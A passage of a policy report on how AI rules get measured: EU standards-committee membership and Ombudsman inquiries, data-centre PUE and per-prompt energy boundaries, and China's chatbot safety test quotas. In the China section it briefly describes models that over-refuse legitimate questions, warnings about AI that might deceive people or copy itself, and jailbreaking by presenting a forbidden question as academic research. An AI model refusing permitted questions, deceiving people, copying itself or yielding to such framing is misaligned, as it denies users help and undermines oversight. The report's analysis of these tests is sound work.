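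The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independents, 62 percent of its sample would have come from outside the corporations. Grouping them with the corporations is defensible, because consultants do not have to disclose which clients pay them to attend.

Both counts could also be skewed. The Commission says there are more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search missed many of them. Consultants looking for clients may advertise their committee work more than civil servants do, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias. People who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire.

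Representatives of American technology companies are far from a majority. Of the corporate representatives Corporate Europe Observatory identified, more than half work for European companies. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, work for American ones, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. Civil society also has 13 representatives.

The mirror committees appear more tilted toward industry, and they matter more for the votes. Industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society accounts for 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence how the committee reaches it.

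### Time, fees and documents

Joining a national delegation usually means paying the national body a membership fee, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. A multinational can pay for people to join the delegation in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view. The expert later realised that they all had the same line manager.

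Time may be a greater obstacle than money. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said that collecting feedback and attending the meetings was "a full-time job". Someone from another non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

The EU tries to compensate for this by funding four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. According to the European Commission, they receive about €4.2 million a year in total, but that has to cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. They cannot vote on the standards, but they can hold influential positions. For example, Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on quality management and risk management.

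The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation should make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. But SMEunited, a small-business association, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

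### Why headcounts don't reveal influence

These numbers cannot show who shaped a particular clause. An editor who arrives with a finished draft may have more influence than ten people who attend occasionally. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies often contribute their internal policies as a starting point. A company spends less to comply with a standard that is close to its existing policy.

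Companies also don't all want the same thing. The inspection company DEKRA, which has two representatives on the committee, might earn money from strict tests that a software developer would prefer to avoid. A company that already meets a demanding standard may want its competitors to have to meet it too.

In the dispute over risk, the companies that favoured ISO/IEC 42001 lost, even though the Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. They may have had more success in keeping requirements flexible. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said that many participants prefer descriptions of best practice to enforceable requirements, and the published drafts leave many choices to providers. But experts could also have left those choices open because they sincerely doubt that one threshold suits every use of AI.

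To trace influence on a standard, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on each clause, the names of the commenters' employers, and the committee's reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. The published drafts show that the definition of harm no longer includes environmental damage unless it also affects people, but they don't show who asked for this change or who objected to it.

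### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Much of the missing information is confidential. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without consent. Even the Commission cannot look up experts' employers on the committee's online platform, which lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

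In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's position seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice had treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law partly because the Commission supervised its development.

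The Commission conceded more in its reply of February 2026. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process in detail and checking the final standards, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC decide the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

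The European Commission argued that the 2024 ruling on public access to standards does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect before citation. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against excluding those companies but a much weaker one against disclosure, since a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee.

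European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in access extends to minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency, and publicised them two days later in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

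This outcome supports the Commission's claim that its review is more than a formality. It does not settle whether industry has too much influence, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

### The law waits for the standards

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025 in an updated request. According to the European Parliament, they also missed the August deadline.

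The high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Fortuna reported that Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch called the wider package a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and warned that biased AI could deny people loans without their knowledge.

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the law postponed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Late standards were only one of the legislators' reasons for the delay.

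The postponement gives companies that want the rules to apply later a reason to slow the committee down. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of doing so deliberately, to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and a disagreement over the meaning of risk could take a year even if no one were stalling.

The new dates may also be tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the standards on accuracy and robustness would have to enter public enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027. Skipping the Formal Vote could save time.

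If the standards still don't arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead. Article 41 allows this if CEN and CENELEC miss a deadline or their standards do not adequately protect fundamental rights, provided the Commission has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Common specifications would make a public institution directly responsible for the measurement definition, though perhaps only temporarily, because the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

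## Energy reporting and the choice of system boundary

The EU has no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy yet, but it has already put a standard's measurement definition for energy into law. The definition concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI models run. Its metric is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

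At a PUE of 1.0, cooling, lighting and power conversion would use no energy. At 1.5, they use half a unit of energy for every unit that reaches the computers. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do with that energy.

### Where the meter goes

The international standard ISO/IEC 30134-2 and its European counterpart, EN 50600-4-2, define PUE over a full year. They let operators measure the computing energy at any of three places:

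- **Category 1:** where electricity leaves the uninterruptible power supply, the backup system that bridges power cuts
- **Category 2:** where it leaves the power distribution units, which divide the supply among the racks of computers
- **Category 3:** where it enters the computers themselves

Some electricity turns into heat on the way from the backup system to the computers. Under category 1 this loss counts as computing, and under category 3 it counts as overhead. If a data centre draws 12.7 megawatts (MW), of which 10.3 MW leave the backup system and 10 MW reach the computers, its PUE is 1.23 under category 1 and 1.27 under category 3.

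The boundary also divides the cooling system, because fans inside a server count as computing equipment while fans in the room count as overhead. If an operator lets the room get warmer, the room's cooling uses less energy and the server fans may use more. PUE then improves even if total energy use stays the same.

### How PUE entered the law

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) began the first phase of an EU rating scheme for data centres. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), it created a European database and required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report to it. The indicators they must report include PUE. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that only 36 percent of data centres had disclosed their energy use.

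Germany went further and set limits on PUE. Under its Energy Efficiency Act, as enacted in 2023, data centres that opened before July 2026 must reach an annual average PUE of 1.5 or less from July 2027, and 1.3 or less from July 2030. Newer ones must reach 1.2 or less within two years of opening. The governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to cut the Act back to what EU law requires, which so far does not include a maximum PUE.

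The EU's next step is a label that rates the energy efficiency of data centres. The European Commission's March 2026 draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would base a data centre's efficiency class on PUE alone. Class A ends at 1.15, B at 1.25 and C at 1.35, where D begins. The data centre with two possible meter readings would get a B under category 1 and a C under category 3.

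The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, and adopted the scheme on 21 September, so the final class limits may differ. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes the scheme as an A to G scale for energy and water efficiency. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules. It adds that the first labels should appear in 2027 and that the Commission plans a review by the end of 2028.

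### A saving that lowers the grade

Suppose a data centre uses 10 MW for computing and 3 MW for overhead. Its PUE is 13 ÷ 10 = 1.30. The operator then installs better servers that do the same work with 8 MW, while the overhead stays at 3 MW. Total use falls 15 percent, from 13 to 11 MW, but PUE rises to 11 ÷ 8 = 1.375.

Under the March draft, this data centre would drop from class C to class D because it saved energy. In Germany, the same saving would push it over the 2030 limit, which it had previously met. The operator could return to a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.30 by running servers that do no useful work.

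In practice some of the overhead would fall too, because servers that use less electricity give off less heat. But PUE would stay at 1.30 only if the overhead fell by 20 percent, to 2.4 MW. Lighting doesn't depend on the servers, and cooling equipment often works less efficiently below full load.

Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft because its simplified label did not address the efficiency of the computing equipment. Uptime, which advises data centre operators, still thought operators could broadly accept the label.

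There are reasonable arguments for PUE. Many operators rent out space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so including the servers in the metric would mean grading operators on their customers' purchases. It is also hard to agree on a unit of useful computing that covers a bank's database, a film stream and a chatbot. PUE needs only electricity meters, and it measures the part of the energy use that the operator can control. It works well for comparing two cooling systems that serve the same computers, but it becomes a problem when a regulator uses it to grade the whole data centre.

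Location also matters, because a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in northern Sweden. Peters (2026), in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, reported that the technology industry association CCIA objected when the Commission adopted the scheme. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission's stated aim is to make it easier to compare data centres in the same region, which is narrower than ranking all European data centres. The label also covers things that PUE leaves out, such as the reuse of waste heat and on-site clean power. These have caused disputes too, and Stan reports that a disagreement over nuclear power delayed the label.

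A poor grade on a label does some harm to an operator's reputation and perhaps drives away some customers. The consequences could soon be more serious, because the Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. Its consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and it plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. If the proposal sets a maximum PUE, legal compliance will depend on a metric that the EU first used for reporting, and operators will already have built their metering around it.

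### The energy of one prompt

PUE applies to a building, so a user or regulator who wants to compare AI models needs a different metric, such as energy per prompt, and a new system boundary.

The most detailed company figures come from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the machines that answer text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. They metered each machine's power supply and recorded how long the machine worked for a given model and how long it stood idle. They multiplied power by time and by the site's PUE, then divided the total energy by the number of prompts.

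The study, whose authors all work at Google, gives two results for the median text prompt in May 2025, in watt-hours (Wh):

| Component | Full boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | left out |
| Machines waiting in reserve | 0.02 | left out |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | left out |
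| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Google needs the ordinary processors to run the AI chips, and it keeps reserve machines for periods of heavy use and machine failures. Elsworth and colleagues therefore prefer the full boundary. They calculated the narrow figure for comparison with earlier studies, many of which tested busy chips in a laboratory.

If a law capped energy use at 0.2 Wh per text prompt, Gemini would comply when measured on the narrow boundary but exceed the limit on the full one, even though the same machines were answering the same kinds of question.

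The difference between 0.24 Wh and 0.10 Wh has two causes. Counting only the working chips reduces the figure to 0.14 Wh. The rest of the reduction comes from using only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. A law could define the boundary precisely and still leave companies free to measure only their most efficient sites.

The metric is also a choice. Elsworth and colleagues report a median because a few prompts, such as very long ones, use far more energy than the rest and would pull up an average. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by that figure, and report the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose 60 percent of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh on average and 40 percent to a large one that uses 2 Wh. The median by this method is 0.2 Wh, but the average across all prompts is 0.92 Wh. The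 median is useful to someone who wants to know how much energy a typical question uses. It is nearly useless to a grid operator, who needs the total energy use and can only get it by multiplying the average by the number of prompts.

Even the full boundary leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. The figure covers only text prompts, so it doesn't measure the energy Gemini uses to generate a video.

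Google's study is still much better than a number published without an explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what this included. Without knowing the boundary, readers can't tell whether to compare it with Google's full figure, which is close, or its narrow one, which is less than a third as large. Outsiders can't repeat Google's measurements either, because the measurements rely on the company's internal data, but they can see which components to add or remove.

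Laboratory tests of the same model also give different results. Elsworth and colleagues cite two methods whose results for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, differ sixfold, from about 0.28 to 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. One common reason for such gaps is *batching*, in which a chip handles several prompts at once and so uses less energy on each. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, tests prompts one at a time to make models easier to compare, whereas commercial services batch them.

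### What 134 estimates disagree about

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, tried to make published energy estimates comparable. The database contains 134 estimates from 13 sources for 20 tasks, from classifying a text to a day's work with coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own). For each estimate, Bahi recorded whether it includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, the building's overhead and the manufacture of the hardware. Each of these five items gets one of five labels, including "partial" and "unknown".

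The estimates' system boundaries vary widely. Of the 132 estimates that give an energy value, 127 include the chips and 112 include the rest of the server, but only one fully includes idle machines. Seven, from two sources, cover everything except manufacture. Five, including Altman's, have no stated boundary.

Bahi then scaled the estimates to a common boundary, which covers the server and the building's overhead but not idle machines or manufacturing. Bahi multiplied estimates that count only the chips by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its chip figure, and those that include the server but not the building by 1.13, a typical PUE. The other 110 estimates did not change.

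The method is slightly inconsistent because Google's full figure includes idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary leaves out. This makes the factor of 1.72 somewhat too high, and without idle machines it would be about 1.6. Bahi also tested the method on Google's own numbers. Scaling raises the narrow figure from 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh, still well below the full 0.24 Wh, because a boundary factor cannot correct for a sample of unusually efficient sites.

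Bahi attributes most of the disagreement among published figures to what a study counts and which task it measures. But the results suggest that the task and the system matter much more than the boundary. After scaling, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold difference. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest is a 2023 estimate based on early guesses about ChatGPT. By comparison, Google's boundary choice changes its result by a factor of 1.7, or 2.4 with the selected sites.

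When Bahi compared only estimates for the standard version of a major chatbot or a similar large service, five of them fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than five measurements would be, because only Google's figure is a measurement. Three are calculations from assumptions about hardware and use, and the fifth is a number Altman gave without explanation.

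The database has other weaknesses, most of which Bahi points out. A single modelling study supplies 91 of the 134 estimates, and 12 of the 19 tasks with a reference value depend on one source. Bahi also warns against using the database for regulatory reporting.

The differences between tasks are larger than any of these uncertainties. Bahi's reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a model that reasons at length first, and 150 Wh for one coding agent task. The agent figure comes from one person's records and could plausibly be from 60 to 290 Wh. Even the low end is over 170 times the chat answer, because an agent calls the model many times and rereads a growing record of its work at each step.

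A regulator who defined the system boundary perfectly but set an energy limit per prompt would apply the same limit to a question about the weather and a request to rewrite a program. A limit per *token*, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes, would avoid this, but it would make a wordy model look as efficient as one that reaches the same answer with a tenth of the text.

### The AI Act's duty to document energy use

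Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption", but it sets no limit on that consumption. If the energy use is unknown, providers may base the figure on the computing resources used. They must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request but need not publish it.

The vagueness was partly a concession to the difficulty of measuring energy use. In 2024 Irina Orssich, who headed AI policy at the Commission, said that energy had come up in the negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it". According to Fortuna, she added that the Commission was looking for benchmarks.

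A hypothetical training run shows how much the Act leaves open. A company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips that each draw 0.7 kilowatts. The chips alone use 15.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The AI Energy Score suggests adding 30 percent for the rest of the server and assuming a PUE of 1.2, which would raise the total to 23.6 GWh. Both figures are honest estimates of the energy used. The company might also have spent months on experiments and abandoned runs, and Annex XI doesn't settle whether those belong to "the model".

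It is unclear whether the duty covers the model's use after training. Annex XI lists energy among information about the model's development, which suggests it covers only training. But the Commission's consultation treated the duty as covering both training and operation, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). For a popular chatbot, operation could easily consume more energy than training.

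Article 53(5) allows the Commission to fill this gap through delegated acts, which are binding rules that add detail to a law. These acts may set out how providers should measure and calculate, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission wouldn't need CEN, CENELEC or a harmonised standard to do this. The standards bodies have a separate role under Article 40(2), which provides for requests for standards on the energy efficiency of AI, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

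### An exemption in the Code of Practice

For now, most providers can use the Code of Practice, the voluntary guidance for general-purpose AI models. According to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that publishes its own method for measuring AI's emissions, providers use the Code's documentation form to report energy consumption during training and, where applicable, during use. But they may omit the figure if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider".

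This exemption would matter most to companies that rent their computers. A company that trains a model in someone else's data centre may not know the building's PUE or the servers' exact power draw. But it knows from its invoices how many chips it rented and for how long, and Annex XI lets it estimate energy use from those figures. The exemption therefore looks hard to justify under the Act, at least for providers that have such invoices.

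Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, made a broader version of this argument in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. He argued that the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* reports that Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission why it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and how it would decide whether to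 give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had proposed.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to achieve what the Act intended for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). As in the JTC 21 inquiry, her advice is not binding, so the decision does not remove the exemption.

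The Commission's answer may come from a study it ordered on measuring and promoting energy-efficient AI. The study's consultation of AI developers ran until 15 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers both training and use, and should contribute to a measurement framework for the Act and possibly to an energy label for AI. A label would make the choice of boundary matter more, since customers would see a result that only authorities can now request.

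### Rival methods

Several organisations have written methods or guidance that the Commission could borrow. The system boundary differs between these documents, and some contain no measurement definition.

France's AFNOR published AFNOR Spec 2314, a guide to "frugal AI", in 2024. It takes a *life-cycle* approach, which includes making the hardware as well as running it, and it also covers whether a task needs AI at all. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also gives guidance on assessing AI systems over their life cycle in ITU-T L.1801.

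Mistral AI, a French company, used AFNOR's method to assess its model Mistral Large 2. Elsworth and colleagues quote its results for a 400-token answer as 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. Google's figures for the median Gemini prompt are 0.03 grams and 0.26 millilitres. The two assessments differ in model, answer length, electricity supply and system boundary, so these figures do not show that Gemini is 38 times cleaner. Mistral did not disclose energy per answer, the quantity closest to what the AI Act requires.

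The Green Software Foundation's method, Software Carbon Intensity for AI, builds on a formula that ISO and IEC have published as a standard:

score = (energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + emissions from making the hardware) ÷ number of units of work

The unit of work could be a token or a prompt. The AI version has separate scores for the company that develops a model and the company that uses it, so a hospital running a chatbot doesn't have to account for training the model. The formula is based on the electricity grid where the computers run, and companies cannot subtract clean power they have bought elsewhere.

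That rule would make a large difference to Google's reported emissions. In 2024 the local grids supplying its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, but Google counted 94 after subtracting its clean energy purchases. The electricity for a median prompt therefore causes 0.023 grams of emissions by Google's method and 0.083 grams by the local grid average.

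Two other documents are technical reports, which describe a subject but set no requirements for a company to comply with. ISO/IEC TR 20226 gives an overview of the environmental aspects of AI systems, and CEN/CLC/TR 18145, from JTC 21, covers environmentally sustainable AI. IEEE P7100 is a draft standard from the engineers' association IEEE for measuring AI's environmental impact.

| Method | What it counts | Obstacle to use under Annex XI |
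|---|---|---|
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | The service's life cycle, including hardware | A national guide, not a European standard |
| ITU-T L.1801 | The system's life cycle | Guidance broader than energy |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | Environmental sustainability in general | No requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Environmental aspects over the life cycle | No requirements |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Energy, local grid emissions and hardware | Reports carbon, not energy |
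| IEEE P7100 | Environmental impacts of AI systems | Still a project |

PUE is the only metric discussed here with direct legal consequences, and it applies to buildings. For AI models, CEN/CLC/TR 18145 probably has the best institutional position, because JTC 21 could develop it into a European standard. Software Carbon Intensity for AI is more developed as a method, with a formula that companies can already apply. But a delegated act under Article 53(5) would take precedence over both, so a binding boundary is most likely to emerge from the Commission's study, even though the study is not a standard.

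### Who would gain from each boundary

A company's preferred boundary often depends on where it wastes least.

| What the method counts | Who looks better | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| Working AI chips only | Companies with inefficient buildings or many idle machines | Companies that have invested in efficient cooling |
| Whole servers, idle machines and overhead | Large companies with steady traffic | Small providers that need spare machines for busy hours |
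| Training as well as use | Companies that spread training over very many prompts | Makers of large models with few users |
| Manufacture of the hardware | Companies that keep chips for years | Companies that replace them often |
| Emissions after clean power purchases | Companies that buy a lot of clean power | Companies that rely on a clean local grid |

Suppose a small provider runs the same chips and servers as Google, so that a prompt uses 0.14 Wh in the chips and 0.06 Wh in the rest of the server. Its traffic is uneven, so idle machines add 0.10 Wh, and its rented data centre has a PUE of 1.4. Measured on the full boundary, its prompt uses 0.30 × 1.4 = 0.42 Wh, compared with Google's 0.24 Wh. Counting only the chips, both providers use 0.14 Wh. Google's proposal to make the full boundary a common standard is well argued, but it would also suit Google, whose data centres have an average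 PUE of 1.09.

Including training can change the energy figure per prompt even more. If a training run uses 20 GWh and the model then answers 10 billion prompts, training adds 2 Wh to each. If it answers a trillion, training adds 0.02 Wh. The provider would have to estimate the total number of prompts in advance or wait until it retires the model to count them.

The Commission could avoid choosing a single boundary by requiring providers to report the components separately, as Google did. Anyone could then add up the ones they need. Companies might object that figures for idle machines reveal how much spare capacity they have, and small providers would need data from the firms that rent them computers. An energy label or a legal cap would still need a single number, so someone would have to decide which components to add.

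## Test quotas and compute counts already in AI rules

Some AI rules already depend on specific numbers, although the EU has not yet settled how to measure an AI model's accuracy or energy use. China tests public chatbots with set sample sizes and pass marks. The EU and some American states count the arithmetic operations used to train a model to decide which developers have extra duties.

### China's test for public chatbots

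China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and are about as vague as the AI Act. For example, they require effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots and image generators, must also complete a security assessment and a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles the filings.

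TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the measurement definition. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out how providers should test their services and directed them to submit the results when they file. GB/T 45654, a national standard based on that document, took effect in November 2025. Its English translation is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

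Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
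| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical answers | 20 |

The provider writes three banks of questions, renews them at least once a month and draws random samples from them:

| What the test checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% are |
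| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third test is a sensible check against models that refuse every question. Such a model would pass the second test and probably the first, just as a hiring program that rejects everybody can be 95 percent accurate. The questions a model must answer cover topics such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

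The 90 percent minimum applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. A model that gives safe answers 85 percent of the time fails, even if the company's filter would catch nearly all the bad answers before a user saw them.

The metric weights all bad answers equally. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass with 75 other mistakes.

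The test also leaves out the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but the list of 31 risks names none of these. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise noticed in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the draft national standard had dropped the passage.

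### How much a 90 percent pass mark proves

Suppose a model's true rate of safe answers is 89 percent, so it ought to fail. In a sample of 1,000 questions it will give 890 safe answers on average, but the number varies from sample to sample. The standard deviation, the typical size of that variation, is

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

The pass mark of 900 is therefore only about one standard deviation above the average, and the model passes about one time in six.

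The standard requires two checks of this kind, one in which people judge the answers and one in which software does. If each check uses its own sample and makes no mistakes, bad models find it much harder to pass, but good ones also fail more often:

| True rate of safe answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
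| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A model that should pass, at 91 percent, would fail almost a quarter of the time. These figures assume a very large question bank. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it. If the model also always answers a given question the same way, the 89 percent model's chance of passing one check falls from one in six to about one in eleven.

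The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 94 percent of the questions it should refuse has a more than one in four chance of scoring at least 95 percent on a sample of 300.

Larger samples would solve most of this, but they can't correct for questions that are too easy. With 10,000 questions, the 89 percent model would pass a single check less than once in a thousand attempts.

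### Who writes the questions and grades the answers

The provider does both itself or hires a company to do them. Bit Wise reported in 2024 that, according to people in the industry, practically nobody had hired one. If the provider tested its own service, the 2024 document required at least three senior people, including the provider's legal representative, to sign the report.

A provider can influence the result more by writing the questions than by relying on luck. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of easy questions safely and 80 percent of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, its rate is 89.5 percent and it should fail. If only 40 percent are hard, its rate is 91.4 percent and it should pass. The standard fixes how many questions each risk needs, but not how hard they must be. According to Bit Wise, the draft also didn't require testers to try to trick the model, for example by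 presenting a forbidden question as academic research.

Another weakness of the software check is that it can use the same keyword lists and classifiers that the provider used to clean its training data. If a classifier misses a coded insult, the insult stays in the training data, and the classifier will miss it again when the model repeats it.

Companies also helped to write the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists 41 organisations that drafted it, more than half of them companies, including DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. This public list also names the individual drafters, whereas CEN and CENELEC publish no such list for JTC 21.

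### A recommended standard behind a compulsory filing

On paper, the Chinese test is surprisingly flexible, since GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard. The 2024 document only recommended a size for the main question bank, and missing a recommendation did not affect the overall result. A provider could also use a different safety measure if it proved that the effect was the same. GB/T 45654 keeps the 90 percent pass mark in its main text but moves the sample sizes and refusal rates to an annex headed "for reference".

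The test is enforced through the filing process. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this process in 2024. A company submits its self-assessment, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the authorities accounts to test the model before launch. If the authorities don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

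Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that lawyers had seen many firms merely register their assessments, without needing a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described something closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts fit Sheehan's description better, though the lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing and differed between companies.

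The regulator's own test has no published pass mark. Fortuna reported that one company failed the first round without learning why. There are also signs that officials expect more than the standard does:

| | Published standard | Reported in practice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | At least 2,000 | 5,000 to 10,000, or 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
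| Refusal rate for those questions | At least 95% | At least 97% |

The lower range for test questions and the 97 percent figure are advice from NetEase, as Bit Wise reported. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding, and it later helped draft the national standard. The other figures come from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which is quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). All of these figures predate the national standard. Still, both accounts suggest that the published numbers are a minimum and that the threshold a company must actually meet depends on officials.

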